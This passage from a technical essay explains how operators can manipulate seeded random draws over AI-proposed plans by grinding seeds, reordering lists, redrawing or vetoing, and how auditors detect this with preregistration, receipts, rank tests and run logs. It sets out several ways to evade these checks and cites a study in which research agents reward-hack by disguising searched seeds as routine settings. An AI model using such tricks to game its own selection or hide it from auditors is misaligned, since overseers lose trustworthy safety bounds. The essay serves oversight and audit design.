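Each extra entry gives the administrator another try without changing the seed. Eastlake therefore advises leaving the published list alone even if someone on it may be ineligible. If the program selects an ineligible person, the administrator skips that name and lets the program continue.

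Reordering the list to put the favorite in the selected position doesn't even require a search. Other changes work like this:

| Change after the seed is known | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rewording an option | If the rule hashes the text of the options, one added comma can change the pick |
| Correcting a score or moving the cutoff | Different options survive, and the survivors get new numbers |
| Switching to another generator or hash function | The same seed gives an unrelated pick |
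| Rerunning after a "crash" | If the program takes anything from the clock or from leftover memory, the operator gets a second result |
| Vetoing the pick and drawing again | The operator sees a second result after rejecting the first |

Even an honest correction counts as another try if whoever decides on it knows what the old version selected. An operator who can justify three orders for the list, two hash functions and two ways of rounding the seed can combine them in 12 ways, which allows up to 12 tries.

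### How plausible choices produced a chosen curve

Cryptographers have shown how quickly such choices add up. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the traffic on the internet, and its users normally share a few standard curves, each defined by several large numbers. A standards body that secretly knew how to break one curve in a million could search for a weak curve that passes every public test and publish it as the standard.

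Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, worked out how large a search the public might fail to notice. They wrote from a saboteur's point of view to expose the problem, and they do not say whether anyone has manipulated a standard this way. As a harmless substitute for a secret weakness, they searched for curves whose numbers contain BADA55 in base 16, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F.

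Bernstein and colleagues began with curves that a program calculates by hashing a published seed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standard curves of this kind and never explained where their seeds came from. The researchers tried seed after seed until they found a secure-looking curve with a number that began with BADA55EC, a 1 in 4.3 billion chance. One such search took seven hours on 41 graphics processors. On their website, where they call themselves the BADA55 Research Team, they point out that checking such a curve confirms only that someone calculated the hash correctly. The curve would pass even if its seed had not been chosen at random.

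A German-led consortium called Brainpool had tried to solve this problem by replacing unexplained seeds with digits of the mathematical constant e (2.718...). Nobody can choose the digits of e, but a designer can choose which constant to use and what to do with its digits. Bernstein and colleagues programmed these options, each of which they thought the public would accept:

| Choice | Number of options |
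|---|---|
| The constant, such as π, e, √2 or cos(1), or 1 divided by it | almost 34 |
| How to extract digits from the constant | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of a counter for trying successive curves | 9 |
| Length of the input to the hash function | 6 |
| Order in which to store the bytes | 2 |
| How to derive one of the curve's two coefficients from the other's seed | 8 |

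Together, these options give roughly a million procedures. The researchers ran about 2^20 of them, which is 20 bits of selection. About one in 2^17 (131,072) procedures puts BADA55 somewhere in the relevant number, so they could expect about eight successes. They presented one, which started from cos(1), and gave a plausible reason for every step.

Johannes Merkle, a co-author of a technical document on the Brainpool curves, objected that cos(1) was an arbitrary choice. The BADA55 Research Team's *New VPR curves* (2015) recounts that the group responded with a second curve, which started from e and also contained BADA55. Merkle's objection ruled out one suspicious choice, but many combinations of other choices could still produce BADA55. Bernstein and colleagues say that people who see a single procedure usually notice only a few of the choices behind it and find it inconceivable that there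 could be a million alternatives.

Stricter rules reduced this freedom but did not remove it. One proposal was to take the smallest number that gives a secure curve, but a designer can still choose what counts as secure, which type of curve to use and how to define "smallest". The researchers counted 294,912 combinations of such choices (18.2 bits). For a rule that takes the fastest secure curve, they estimated fewer than 960 (under 10 bits). They knew of no proposal that left only one.

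*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) shows that such a designer's chance of finding a weak curve follows the same formula as the chance of finding a wanted option by grinding seeds. According to *Selmer-Inspired Elliptic Curve Generation* (2025), the unexplained seeds still cause distrust of the NIST curves, although nobody is known to have broken one.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that Brainpool's published procedure didn't produce most of its published curves, and they found no sign that anyone had noticed. Publishing a rule is of little use if nobody runs it, so before a draw, an auditor should run the published program on a few practice seeds and compare the results with a separate calculation.

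One response to the curve problem was to fix the design first and then bring in new randomness. In *Trap Me If You Can*, Baignères, Delerablée and colleagues (2015) published hashes of the files describing their design and their method of obtaining a seed. They proposed combining lotteries from several countries, and the project's website, CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve*, lists draws from February 2016. The designers could still choose among a great many procedures, but if they chose before the lotteries, they couldn't know which curve any procedure would produce. Likewise, the operator of a random draw can have plenty of freedom in designing it, as long as the design is fixed before the seed appears.

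### Redraws, rejections and vetoes

Sometimes a draw selects an option that nobody can carry out. A rejection rule fixed in advance can handle this with a known effect on the probabilities. If the rule accepts a share A of honest draws, redrawing until one is accepted makes each acceptable option 1/A times as likely, however many redraws it takes. For example, if two of eight equally likely plans need a part that is out of stock, A is 0.75, and the chance of each of the other six rises from 1/8 to 1/6, which is 1.33 times as high. For a q-quantilizer, the cap on the probability ratio rises from 1/q to 1/(qA).

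This calculation assumes that the rule leaves no room for judgment and that nobody with a stake in the outcome controls the facts the rule depends on. "Reject plans that need a part listed as out of stock on June 1" is a usable rule, but "Reject unsuitable plans" would let the operator decide what is unsuitable after seeing the pick.

The IETF has used both kinds of redraw. Its rules limit how many committee members can share a main affiliation, and the IETF (2012) announced that the administrator had passed over one volunteer from Huawei and one from Cisco for this reason. In the IETF's *Nomcom 2015* (2015), the chair reported that one of the ten people selected couldn't serve. The chair planned to rerun the program with the same seeds and take the eleventh person. Neither case gave the administrator a new try, because the rules and seeds already determined who came next.

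In 2006, the chair, Andrew Lange, drew again with a new seed. Farber (2006) reproduces his announcement in *more on Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*. The list of volunteers had come out late and included someone who wasn't eligible. The draw hadn't selected that person, but Lange decided to remove the name and rerun the program with new stock-market figures to avoid any doubt about the process.

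Klensin (2006), in *Re*, a reply on the IETF's mailing list, argued that this introduced bias. A second draw is unbiased if the decision to hold it is made before anyone knows the first result. If someone can see the first result before choosing whether to keep it, the selection is no longer strictly random, whatever their motives. Another reply, *Re* (2006), asked for a written procedure for exceptions that would leave the administrator no discretion.

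There was also a good argument for drawing again. Farber (2006), in *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*, reproduces a message whose writer pointed out that nobody had been able to challenge the list before the random figures became available. The writer had considered asking for a redraw for that reason alone, even before the ineligible name came to light. Someone could have adjusted a list released that late to suit the seed, so the first result may not have been trustworthy either.

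Lange's redraw allowed two tries, so it could at most double anyone's chance. If there were 100 volunteers, an administrator with a favorite could have raised that person's chance from 10% to 19%. Nothing in the messages suggests that Lange had a favorite. A rule that voids any draw whose list is late, whatever the result, would have determined whether to redraw without giving anyone a choice.

A veto is more dangerous than a rejection rule, because its holder can decide case by case. If someone with a stake can veto the pick and demand another, each veto gives them one more try. With eight equally likely plans and two vetoes, their chance of getting their favorite rises from 12.5% to 33%, or to 37.5% if a vetoed plan can't come up again. With no limit on vetoes, they can keep vetoing until their favorite comes up.

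People still need a way to stop a plan that looks dangerous, but it is safest not to let them replace it with another draw. After a veto, the operator either does nothing or carries out a default named in advance, such as keeping the current maintenance schedule. Whoever holds the veto can then choose between the pick and the default, so the default must be one that everyone could accept every time. If a redraw is unavoidable, the designer should limit the number of vetoes and count each one as a try.

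### What preregistration adds

Scientists have a similar problem when they can analyze the same data in many ways and report only the analysis that worked. Many now preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and methods in a dated public registry before collecting data. Two papers from June 2026 apply preregistration to research with language models, which is especially easy to repeat until it gives the desired result.

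Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, considers experiments with AI agents as participants. The experimenter can change the prompt, the model, the seed, the number of retries or the way a program reads the answers, often for a few cents per run. To show how these choices affect results, Vaccaro simulated tests of anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse.

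Researchers using Vaccaro's template are asked to specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the random seeds, the retry limits and how they will treat refused or malformed answers. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can adapt the experiment later if they state the rule in advance, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

A similar form would prompt the operator of a draw to settle details that they might otherwise overlook until after the seed was known. The registry's date would prove that they had settled them in time, whereas an operator could change the date on their own file.

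Preregistration doesn't help if the operator can already calculate the result. An operator could try 1,000 seeds, register the favorite and then run the draw as registered. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) identify the same weakness in research with language models. Preregistration protects a study only if the data don't exist yet, but a researcher can query a released model as often as they like before registering anything. They propose registering the whole analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterward.

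The researchers tested this on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific reviews from 2020 were AI-written, although the researchers presumed that people had written them all. In the other, models picked the lower-calorie day from each of 100 pairs of daily food logs, where neither day was lower on average. A setup counted as hacked if it produced a false effect of at least 3 percentage points. Across 20 models and 11 setups, the false effect did not carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. In the researchers' own preregistered run, it did not carry over in six of seven cases.

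So in roughly a quarter of the cases, a setup chosen to mislead on one model also misled on the next. This isn't surprising, since a new model may behave like older ones. Lottery numbers are independent from week to week, so a setup that produced the favorite with last week's numbers is no more likely to produce it with next week's. Practice runs are therefore harmless in a draw with a future seed, but they can shape the final result in Vaccaro's experiments.

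Thomas and colleagues also registered rules for failures. They reran each invalid answer once with the same settings before dropping it, and they discarded any model that gave more than 50% invalid answers. A draw needs similar rules if a language model scores the plans after the seed is known, because each repeated request can return a different score.

In 2023, Horton and colleagues doubted that preregistration was worthwhile for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes a hidden search easier, which increases the need for preregistration. Her answer applies even more strongly to seeds, which usually cost far less to test.

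Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about what they tried. The operator of a draw could also register the same draw eight times, each with the list in a different order, and later mention only the registration that picked the operator's favorite. The operator would get eight tries, even though every registration came before the seed. This also works with published hashes, because nobody can tell from a hash what it commits to. The registry should therefore number its entries and keep them all public, and an auditor should check that only one covers the draw.

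### Allowing for tries that remain

No set of rules covers every case. Eastlake reports that the IETF found new ambiguities in its random sources even after resolving earlier ones. He sees little alternative in such cases to letting the administrator make a reasonable choice. A designer can account for a limited number of these choices in advance. For example, three yes-or-no judgments give the administrator up to 2^3 = 8 tries.

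A designer who wants to keep the cap at 1/q with up to n tries can sample from the top nq of the base distribution instead of the top q. An honest draw then has a cap of 1/(nq), and n tries raise it to:

n × 1/(nq) = 1/q

With q = 0.001 and eight tries, the designer samples from the top 0.008. The cap is then 125 for an honest draw and 1,000, as the designer wanted, for an operator who uses all eight tries. For a randomized satisficer that samples from the base distribution, the designer likewise lowers the threshold until n times as much of that distribution qualifies.

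The cost is a lower average score, because more of the picks come from further down the ranking. If scores follow a bell curve and nobody grinds, a target cap of 1,000 gives these averages:

| Tries allowed for (n) | Share to sample from (nq) | Average score, in standard deviations above the base average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.37 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 2.74 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

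Allowing for eight tries lowers the expected score of an honest draw by 0.63 standard deviations. With 1,000 tries, the system has to sample from the whole base distribution, so the score no longer affects an honest draw. The method works only up to n = 1/q tries, because nq cannot exceed 1. That limit is 1,000 tries here and ten for a 0.1-quantilizer. Beyond it, the designer has to exclude some of the tries or accept a higher cap.

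A rejection rule also uses up part of the allowance. If it accepts a share A of draws, the designer needs to sample from the top nq/A. With q = 0.001, n = 8 and A = 0.8, that is the top 1%. An unlimited veto is so harmful because no value of q can make up for an unlimited n.

### A worked series and its record

Suppose an AI system proposes maintenance plans for three pumping stations, A, B and C, and the operator wants to draw one plan for each. The operator uses one master seed for all three draws, so a cheat would have to grind the three picks together. The target cap is 1,000 for each draw, and the operator allows for three yes-or-no judgments. So with 1,000 sampled plans per station, the program keeps the best eight, which approximates a 0.008-quantilizer.

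The lottery and race results below are the invented ones from Eastlake's worked example, so readers can check the hash values against his. Eastlake used the MD5 hash function, but a new draw should use a stronger one, such as SHA-256.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| **Published June 1** | |
| Registration | Number 14, the only one for these three draws |
| Options | Files of 1,000 plans for each station, sampled with a seed from the May 20 state lottery, and a hash of each file |
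| Scores and cutoff | All scores; best eight plans for each station, numbered 1 to 8 from the highest score; ties go to the plan listed first |
| Program | Version 2.3 and its hash |
| Seed sources | June 12 results of a four-digit lottery, the races at a named track and a six-number lottery, in that order |
| Master seed | Sort each source's numbers from lowest to highest, put a period after each number and a slash after each source, and join them |
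| Rule for each draw | Hash the master seed with counter 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C; divide by 8; add 1 to the remainder |
| Exceptions | Late source: wait seven days, then leave it out. Crash: rerun with the same inputs. Plan needs a road on the city's June 11 closure list: add 3 to the counter and hash again |
| Veto | The safety officer can cancel a pick; that station then keeps its current schedule, with no redraw |
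| Tries allowed for | 8 |
| Deadline for objections | June 10 |
| **Published June 12** | |
| Results | 9319; 2, 5, 12, 8, 10; 9, 18, 26, 34, 41, 45 |
| Master seed | 9319./2.5.8.10.12./9.18.26.34.41.45./ |
| Station A | Hash ends in 3459; remainder 1; plan 2 |
| Station B | Hash ends in 5EC6; remainder 6; plan 7 |
| Station C | Hash ends in 90FA; remainder 2; plan 3 |
| Reruns, exceptions and judgments | None |
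| **Added June 20** | |
| Action | Plans 2, 7 and 3 carried out as published |

The remainders are easy to check by hand. The hash values are in base 16, and 16 is a multiple of 8, so only the last digit affects the remainder. Station A's last digit is 9, which leaves 1 when divided by 8. Station B's is 6, which leaves 6. Station C's is A, which stands for 10 and leaves 2.

If plan 2 at station A had needed a closed road, the program would have hashed the master seed again with counter 3. That hash ends in 7, which selects plan 8. The operator could not have chosen the replacement, because the June 1 entry had already fixed it.

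All three lists had to be final before June 12. If the operator added a fourth station on June 13, they could calculate which position the master seed would select and put a favorite there. The fourth station would therefore need a new registration and a new seed.

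## Judging a draw after it has been made

An auditor often arrives after the operator has published a list, a rule, a seed and a pick. The auditor can rerun the program on the same inputs and compare results. If the results differ, the operator made a mistake, changed something or misreported the pick. A match shows only that this seed selects this option under this rule, so the operator who settled on seed 48 after discarding seven others would still pass.

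Election auditors face the same limit. Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits*, points out that a seeded generator lets others repeat the calculation to confirm that officials followed it. He also wants officials to generate the seed only after publishing the reported result and the vote records, but no one can confirm that timing by repeating the calculation. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) notes that anyone with the seed can work out which ballots officials should have examined, but only people who watched the audit can confirm that officials examined them. In the same way, an auditor of an AI system's draw needs work orders or similar records to confirm that the system carried out the selected plan.

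### What signed receipts add

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, designed a protocol called NoCherry for organizations that let auditors see a random sample of a private dataset. The data holder sends hashes of all its items to several independent servers, which record the arrival time and sign receipts. A public beacon produces a new random value every three seconds, and a value produced after registration determines the sample. Anyone with the receipts can later check the signatures and times, recompute the sample and see whether the holder revealed every selected item. A selected item that the holder doesn't reveal counts as a failure.

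These checks show that the dataset was final before the random value existed, but not how many times the holder went through the process. A holder could register the same data five times, with the items in a different order each time, and publish only the receipts for the most flattering sample. Those receipts would all be genuine. Karamuk and colleagues calculated the effect for a dataset of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a 10% sample. One sample misses all ten bad items 35% of the time, but a holder with five attempts can find such a sample 88% of the time.

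A holder who disliked the result of a draw could blame a faulty server and start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor and the holder agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one registration under that name. After the draw, the auditor checks what the servers registered. The protection fails if all the servers that the auditor relies on collude with the holder, since they could then backdate a registration. Receipts also can't show that the holder registered the right dataset. Similarly, an operator could quietly remove most of the ordinary plans from a list before registering it.

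### A rank test for a long series

Even without receipts, an auditor who knows what the operator wants can detect discarded seeds from a long series of draws. If the auditor suspects that the operator favors cheap plans, they can rank each pick by cost on a scale from 0 (most expensive) to 1 (cheapest). The rank is the chance that an honest draw would give a more expensive plan, plus half the chance of one at the same price. Ranks from honest draws average 0.5, whatever is on the lists. If the operator keeps the cheapest of n tries and ties are rare, the ranks average n/(n + 1), which is 0.667 for two tries and 0.909 for ten. The limit on the win rate is the same fraction.

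The number of draws the auditor needs depends on how much the average rank varies by chance. A single honest rank has a standard deviation of 0.289, and the better of two tries has one of 0.236. Averaging over m draws divides both by √m. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of catching an operator who makes two tries at every draw. The alarm threshold then has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the honest average and 1.282 below the two-try average:

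0.5 + 1.645 × 0.289/√m = 0.667 − 1.282 × 0.236/√m

Solving this gives √m = (0.475 + 0.303)/0.167, or about 4.67, so m is about 22. With 22 draws, the auditor raises the alarm if the average rank exceeds 0.601. Lists of eight equally likely plans need about 23 draws because ties make the ranks slightly less precise. Three draws are enough to catch an operator who makes ten tries at every draw.

An operator who grinds only now and then is much harder to catch. Two tries in one draw out of twenty raise the average rank by a twentieth of 1/6, or 0.0083. The number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of this shift:

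| Share of draws with two tries | Rise in average rank | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.167 | 22 |
| One in two | 0.083 | 99 |
| One in five | 0.033 | about 640 |
| One in twenty | 0.008 | about 10,300 |

A cleverer test on the same ranks would add little to averaging them. If the operator makes two tries in a share f of the draws, a pick at rank u is 1 + f(2u − 1) times as likely as in an honest series. When f is small, the evidence from each pick is proportional to u − 0.5, and averaging the ranks already adds up that evidence.

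A clean result also leaves room for manipulation. If 1,000 draws have an average rank of exactly 0.5, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the operator made two tries in no more than about 9% of them, or about 90 draws.

### Where the test fails

An auditor who doesn't know the operator's goal can test several suspected goals, but each test then needs a stricter threshold. With 20 goals, lowering the false-alarm rate for each from 5% to 0.25% keeps the overall rate at 5% or less, but raises the number of draws needed to detect two tries per draw from 22 to 45. If the operator's real goal has a rank correlation of only 0.5 with a tested goal, a test of that goal alone takes about 100 draws. If the real goal is unrelated to every tested goal, the average ranks stay at 0.5 no matter how long the series is.

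The auditor must choose the goals before looking at the picks. Someone who looks first can nearly always find a ranking that makes an honest series look suspicious, just as someone grinding seeds searches for a result they want. A pattern found afterward can still be convincing if it is extreme enough. Bivol, a Bulgarian investigative outlet, reported that a supposedly random system at the Sofia City Court had assigned one juror to 24 of a judge's 27 cases. It calculated the chance of this as far below one in a trillion trillion. Even if a million other patterns would have looked equally suspicious, luck couldn't explain this one. An official report confirmed that the allocation wasn't random.

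The rank test works because the auditor has the lists and can calculate what an honest draw would do. Readers of published research can't calculate what honest results would look like. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, considers researchers who test the same effect twice and report the larger result. If the true effects follow a bell curve and vary enough between studies, the published results look exactly like honest results from studies of larger effects, so no test that uses only those results can expose the selection.

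Some other kinds of selective reporting leave a visible jump in the results, but they are also hard to detect when few researchers use them. Faridani proved that if true effects cover a range of values and the share of selective reporters among n results is on the order of 1/√n, no valid test detects them more often than it raises false alarms. The rank test can detect an operator who makes two tries in about a 5/√m share of m draws, because it compares the results with a known average. An auditor who sees only the chosen plans, and not the lists they came from, can't make that comparison.

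**Only one draw matters.** An honest draw from eight equally likely plans selects the operator's favorite 12.5% of the time, so no single result is unusual enough for a 5% test. On a long list, with plans ranked from 0 to 1 by the operator's preference, an auditor could flag any pick above 0.95. But an operator who tries two seeds gets such a pick only 9.75% of the time. Checking the average rank across a series of draws doesn't make a single manipulated draw easier to spot. One manipulated draw among 1,000 raises the average by an expected 0.0005, even if the operator tried a million seeds, while chance typically moves the average by 0.009.

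A series that runs from one master seed has the same weakness. An operator who tries two master seeds and keeps the series with the higher average rank sets off an alarm with a 5% false-positive rate only 9.75% of the time. This figure is the same whether the series has 20 draws or 20,000, because the operator chose only once.

**The target is rare.** Suppose the operator in the earlier example tries 1,000 seeds at every draw, looking for a one-in-100,000 option, and keeps the first seed if none of them produces it. Nearly all the picks are then ordinary. The operator has a 90% chance of getting the option within about 230 draws, but the rank test needs about 29,000 draws for a 90% chance of detecting the seed grinding, even when the target ranks highest on the goal being tested. An auditor who had named that exact option beforehand would have strong evidence as soon as it won, but the system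 might already have carried it out by then.

### Records of discarded tries

In some systems, a discarded try leaves a public trace. On the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, participants take turns adding blocks of transactions, and the blocks contribute to a shared random number that determines who gets later turns. A participant with the last few turns in a round of 32 can influence that number by skipping some of them, but everyone can see that the blocks are missing.

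Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated that a participant who would get 10% of the turns by acting honestly could get at most 10.19% by manipulating the draw. They also counted missing blocks at each position over about 125,000 rounds. On average, 0.95% of blocks were missing, with no significant rise near the end of a round, where manipulation would show up. They left open whether a cheat could profit without changing the pattern of missing blocks.

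Seeds that an operator tests on a private computer leave no such gaps, so the auditor has to look for other records.

**Run logs** are useful if they include failures. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, describe an AI agent that designs and runs experiments to train spacecraft controllers. Their system keeps one log of successful experiments and another of everything the agent proposed, including invalid proposals and failed runs. It also limits the agent's number of runs, time and spending. The agent ran 57 experiments on one task and 23 on another, so choosing the best run allowed at most 5.8 bits of selection on the first task and 4.5 on the second.

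A log of this kind can limit n in a random draw if the program records every run somewhere the operator can't edit. Numbering the entries makes deletions visible. But the log covers only runs of that program, and an operator can copy the program to another machine.

**Computing records** can expose runs missing from the log. Suppose that generating and scoring 1,000 plans takes two hours on a graphics processor, and the log lists one run. If the cloud provider billed the operator for 40 hours, the operator had time for 20 runs. Unless the operator can explain the other 38 hours, the auditor should assume 20 tries, or 4.3 bits. This check works only when each try takes a lot of computing time and the auditor knows about all the machines. If the plans already have scores and the seed decides only the final pick, a million tries may take one second and won't show up on any bill.

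Time stamps can show that the list came before the seed. The auditor needs a hash that matches the list used in the draw, and a date for that hash from a party other than the operator, such as a public registry. The seed's source must have published its number after that date.

If the record of a draw is missing, an audit may be unable to establish how the draw was made. The Sofia City Court also used a computer to assign judges to cases. According to BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*, concerns arose about how the system had picked the judge for a bank's insolvency case. The court hadn't sent the record of the initial selection to the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversees Bulgaria's courts, and blamed its internet connection. The council found no evidence for that explanation, and one member spoke of serious suspicions of manipulation, but why the record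 hadn't been sent remained unclear. The European Commission's *Bulgaria* (2016) reports that the Commission had urged the country to make its random allocation system more secure and investigate every suspicion of tampering.

An auditor should ask where any **unexplained constant** in the code, such as the seed 7304118, came from and when someone added it. A familiar seed such as 42 leaves less room for a search but doesn't rule one out. If the auditor would have accepted any of 16 familiar numbers, the operator could have tried all 16, and could also have kept 42 and reordered the list being sampled. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, found that a seed chosen by search can pass for an ordinary reproducibility setting, and that reading more of an agent's activity log helps but isn't always enough to tell the two apart.

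### Rerunning a claim on new seeds

When a developer makes a claim about average performance, such as that a new training method beats an old one, an auditor can rerun the method on seeds the developer didn't choose. This is how the Hearthstone project discovered that an apparent gain was really a small loss. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) analyzes a similar check, in which an inspector compares published results with results on additional datasets. The inspector can detect a false improvement if there are enough published datasets.

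Jain and Linares built such a check into their system. Their agent trained controllers for two simulated tasks, a rendezvous between spacecraft and a docking maneuver around a forbidden zone. The check has four steps:

1. Measure the seed noise. Run a fixed baseline on several seeds (ten in both tasks) and calculate the average and the standard deviation, σ.
2. Rerun the agent's leading configurations on fresh seeds that played no part in finding them. Leave out any rerun whose training error is more than twice that of the original run.
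3. Accept the improvement only if the average on fresh seeds beats the baseline's average by at least 2σ and every run meets the safety requirements.
4. Undo the agent's changes one at a time. Keep a change if undoing it makes the result at least 1σ worse on one seed. Otherwise, test a second seed and keep the change only if the average loss is at least 0.5σ. The simplified version must then pass the 2σ test on fresh seeds.

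Lower numbers are better in both tasks:

| Task | Baseline | Best single run | Accepted configuration, ten fresh seeds | Margin over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous (distance from target) | 4.04 ± 0.26 m | 0.094 m | 0.101 ± 0.007 m | 15.0σ |
| Docking (combined score) | 8.45 ± 1.55 | 0.33 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 5.2σ |

The gains were real, but the configuration with the best single run was the wrong choice both times. In the docking task, the configuration that had scored 0.33 averaged 0.61 on fresh seeds. Jain and Linares replaced it with a larger network that averaged 0.38 and stayed out of the forbidden zone on all ten seeds. In the fourth step of the rendezvous task, they found that four changes made no difference individually, but undoing all four nearly doubled the error, from 0.101 to 0.192 meters, so they kept the changes.

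The 2σ threshold is stricter than it sounds, because σ describes the variation between single runs and an average of ten runs varies much less. If the new configuration is as noisy as the baseline, a gap of 2σ between two ten-run averages is about 4.5 times the typical chance difference. Jain and Linares included the rule about training error to remove runs that a busy computer had disrupted, but it could also remove seeds on which the method really fails, so an auditor who adopts it should report how many runs it excluded. The researchers also used the fresh seeds to choose between leading configurations, which makes the reported averages slightly optimistic, though this hardly matters with margins this large. Each task had only one run of the agent, so the results don't show how reliably the agent would find such a good configuration again.

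Rerunning a draw can't show whether an operator manipulated a one-off pick. Suppose an operator tried seeds until the draw selected plan 5 from eight plans. If an auditor runs the same program on 1,000 new seeds, the program will select plan 5 about 125 times, just as it would if the operator had been honest, because the reruns test only the program, which was fair. Reruns also can't reverse any damage that plan 5 has already done.

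If nobody has carried out the plan yet, the auditor can cancel the draw and require a new one with a seed from an outside source. As with any redraw, the reason for canceling must be one that would have applied to any pick, such as the missing evidence.

### What an auditor may report

The cap on the probability ratio after n tries is n/q, so the auditor's main finding is the value of n that the evidence supports. These are the findings for a q-quantilizer, assuming that the base distribution is sound:

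| Finding | Evidence | What the auditor may say about the safety bound |
|---|---|---|
| One try shown | A single registration; list, scores, program and rules final before an outside seed existed; pick reproduced and carried out; no judgment calls | The cap is 1/q |
| At most n tries shown | The same, with a complete count of judgment calls, vetoes and withheld contributions | The cap is n/q; for example, 80 for eight tries with q = 0.1 |
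| About n tries possible | Computing records leave time for n runs, and each try needs a full run | The cap is about n/q if the operator used no other machines |
| One try claimed | The operator's own log shows one run, and nothing contradicts it | The cap is 1/q only if the log is complete |
| No selection detected in a series | The average rank is below the alarm threshold for a goal named in advance | There is no cap for any single draw; the auditor can state how much selection the test would probably have caught |
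| Selection detected in a series | The average rank is above the threshold | The draws probably didn't have their announced probabilities, so nobody should rely on 1/q |
| Pick not reproduced, or another plan carried out | Recalculation or work records disagree with the published pick | The bound doesn't cover the plan that the operator carried out |
| Number of tries unknown | The pick is reproducible, but the operator could have chosen the seed or changed the list after seeing it | The draw supports no cap; any option that survived the cutoff may have been certain to win |
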